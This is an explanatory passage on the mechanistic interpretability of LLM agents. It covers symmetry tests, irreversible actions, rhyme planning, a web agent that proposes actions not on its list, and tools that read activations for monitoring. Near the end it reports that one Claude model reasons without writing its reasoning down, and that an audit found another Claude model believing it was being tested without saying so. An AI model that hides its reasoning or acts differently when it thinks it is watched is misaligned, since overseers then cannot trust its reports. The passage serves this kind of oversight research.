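Karkada and colleagues still recovered the circle after deleting every month-to-month entry from M, so it doesn't depend only on sentences that mention two months. The use of many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", varies with the season, and their links to the months are enough to put the months in order. The predicted shapes also matched the internal activations of large language models, although the proofs don't cover those models.

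Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other groups. They studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, using a group of 24 transformations that shift chords up or down in pitch and swap major with minor. A symmetric table for 24 chords has 300 separate entries. If M respects the whole group, those entries take at most 19 different values, and this reduced table still explained 82.2% of the variation. In five of seven language models, they also found patterns of spherical symmetry in the activations for stars and other celestial objects.

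An interpreter can treat such a circle like a family of rotated features, because one rotation takes every month to the next. But the interpreter can't tell from the circle alone which algorithm uses it. A model could add months as angles, as the small transformers did with numbers, but a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues, which Karkada and colleagues cite, reports that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. The evidence also concerns what models know about months and chords, not how agents choose actions.

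### Why the tasks themselves are less symmetric

The nodes in the path-finding transformers had arbitrary numbers, but names often carry meaning. A file called "backup" probably matters more than one called "temp", so an agent should treat them differently. Even the months are interchangeable only in questions about intervals, because Christmas is always in December.

Models also learn associations that have nothing to do with a tool's usefulness. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens filled with descriptions of a single tool. The model then chose that tool 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%, although the tool was no better than before. If renaming a tool changes an agent's behaviour, an analyst therefore has to work out whether the old name gave the agent useful information or was just familiar from training.

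Position in the text is often informative too. Copying a file and then deleting the original is different from deleting it first. Only parts of a prompt, such as a list of tools, can be reordered safely. Even there, an ordinary model has different activations for the same tool at different places in the list, because activations for later tools can depend on earlier ones. Many models have a kind of translation symmetry, in which attention depends on the distance between two words rather than their absolute positions, but this symmetry applies to shifting the whole text, not reordering it.

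A goal that singles out particular objects can reduce the number of symmetries. Suppose an agent can write to five colleagues who differ only in their names. There are 120 ways to permute them. If the task is to send Anna a report, only the 24 permutations that leave Anna in place are symmetries. If the agent also has to copy in Ben, only 6 remain. Permuting the names in the task as well restores all 120, just as including the goal's position in the state restored D4 for the two-by-two grid. The analyst then has to change every mention of a colleague, including indirect ones such as "her manager".

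Finally, an agent sees only part of its world. Two links may look equivalent but lead to different pages, and files with similar names may have different contents. A symmetry requires actions to have matching consequences, which the prompt can't guarantee. This problem may even affect Blankenstein and colleagues' supposedly interchangeable tools. After the researchers had removed most of the bias, GPT-4.1 mini still used one weather tool less than the others, perhaps because it had trouble operating that tool.

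### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent's setting can have a group of symmetries even though many of the agent's actions are irreversible, such as sending an email or, in some cases, deleting a file. Every transformation in a group must be reversible, but here the transformations are symmetries of the setting, not the agent's actions.

Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2025), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, study how actions combine. Their running example is a two-by-two grid whose edges wrap around, so that moving up twice brings the agent back to where it started. Compare this with an agent that can delete two files, A and B, where deleting a missing file has no effect. Write 1 for doing nothing:

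| | Moving on the grid | Deleting files |
|---|---|---|
| basic actions | u (up), r (right) | a (delete A), b (delete B) |
| repeating an action | uu = 1, rr = 1 | aa = a, bb = b |
| changing the order | ur = ru | ab = ba |
| all possible effects | 1, u, r, ur | 1, a, b, ab |
| undoing an action | repeat it | impossible |

Both sets contain four effects, and the order of actions doesn't matter in either. The moves form a group, but the deletions form only a monoid. In a monoid, we can combine actions or do nothing, but we can't always undo an action.

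Earlier research on symmetry in agents' representations considered only actions that form groups. Dean and colleagues generalize the equivariance condition to other algebras. Roughly, the representation of the state after an action must match what you get by applying a corresponding internal change to the representation of the state before it. The internal change doesn't need an inverse. For instance, a network could represent the two files as (1, 1) when both exist. Deleting A would multiply the first number by 0 and the second by 1, which gives (0, 1). Applying this change twice has the same effect as applying it once, but no matrix can reverse it, because (0, 1) might have come from either (1, 1) or (0, 1).

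An analyst could therefore look for one matrix per action, as in the test for learned equivariance, but shouldn't expect every matrix to be invertible. Dean and colleagues' framework is purely mathematical, so it doesn't show whether language models represent deletions this way.

The file system still has a symmetry. Swapping files A and B everywhere also swaps the two deletions, and swapping again restores the original. Similarly, rotating a Sokoban board turns a fatal push towards one corner into a fatal push towards another. In the definition P(s,a,s′) = P(gs,ga,gs′), the transformation g must be invertible, but the action a need not be. Irreversible actions therefore don't prevent an analyst from using an explanation for one file as a template for another, although an explanation of how the agent deletes files won't explain how it recovers from a mistake.

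### Planning inside language models

The best-known evidence of planning comes from rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for that word, it wrote a line that ended with "habit" instead.

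The model therefore represented a possible ending in advance, and that ending influenced the words leading up to it. This is part of what Bush and colleagues require of a planning circuit. It is less clear that the model evaluated each candidate by predicting its consequences.

Each explanation also covers only one prompt. The researchers replaced part of the model with a more readable approximation and traced which features influenced which others while the model processed that prompt. A different prompt can activate other features and connect them differently, so every new prompt needs a new analysis. By contrast, the kernels that extend a path in the Sokoban network are the same on every board. Tracing the language model's features gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

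### A web agent that clicks on missing buttons

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) argues that tracing circuits gets much harder once a model acts over many steps. Successful analyses usually assume that a few components are responsible for a behaviour, that the researcher can compare inputs differing in one respect, and that nothing outside the model affects the result. But an agent's context changes after every action, a mistake may not show until several steps later, and a website can change on its own.

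One study tested standard methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it navigated live websites. At each step, the model received a list of valid actions. Of the 2,071 actions it proposed, 32.6% weren't on the list, and these often involved a search box that the page didn't have. The unlisted actions tended to fit a sensible strategy for a different website.

A probe could predict many of the errors before the model had written anything, scoring 0.80 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. So the mistakes were already partly determined by then, but finding the parts of the model responsible was much harder. The best of many combinations of changes to attention heads and other components corrected only 8.9% of the errors and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions.

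Adding a probe's direction to the activations worked far better, correcting 85% of the errors and spoiling 7% of the valid actions. But when Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list with the same options, the same direction corrected only 58% of the errors. The direction must have captured something about the format as well as the error, so it doesn't transfer reliably even to other versions of the same prompt.

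Aghzal and colleagues couldn't match valid actions with errors because the two came from different pages and tasks. They tried to create errors by removing the chosen action from the list, but this worked in only 38% of cases and changed the rest of the episode. Symmetry might help, because reordering the list would be less disruptive. If the model acts correctly with one order and invents a button with another, the two prompts contain the same options and have the same correct answers. An analyst could then swap activations between them to find where the difference arises. This is untested, and it would fail for errors that occur with every order. For later steps, the analyst would also have to force matching actions, as in the proposed experiment on Sokoban.

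### How complete can an explanation be?

Two leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. Google DeepMind's team described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) how it moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on more immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

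An agent's written reasoning is a convenient record of its plans, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. This makes it more urgent for researchers to read activations directly, even if they can't explain every circuit.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable, even in models with up to trillions of parameters. In InceptionV1, where Cammarata and Olah studied rotated feature families, the last layer seemed to consist of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata reports that in later image networks with ordinary architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. If language models are similar, analysts could look for families of related neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder.

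Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In a forum reply in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) describes supporting evidence from the same company, Goodfire, where removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model increased its loss by only 2.9%. According to the same reply, nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether such results apply to those laboratories' unpublished architectures. Readable neurons also wouldn't by themselves explain a decision that develops over many steps. In the Sokoban network, most channels had clear labels, but the researchers still had to work out how the kernels between them built a plan.

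Other tools translate activations into text without tracing a circuit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, reads out intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind already support monitoring at Anthropic, though they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

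Renaming and reordering could help check such tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true. Suppose a description of an agent's activations mentions a plan to email Anna. If we replace Anna with Maria throughout the prompt and the agent emails Maria instead, the new description should mention a plan to email Maria. If it still mentions Anna, or describes a different plan, either the description is wrong or the agent reached the same action in a different way.
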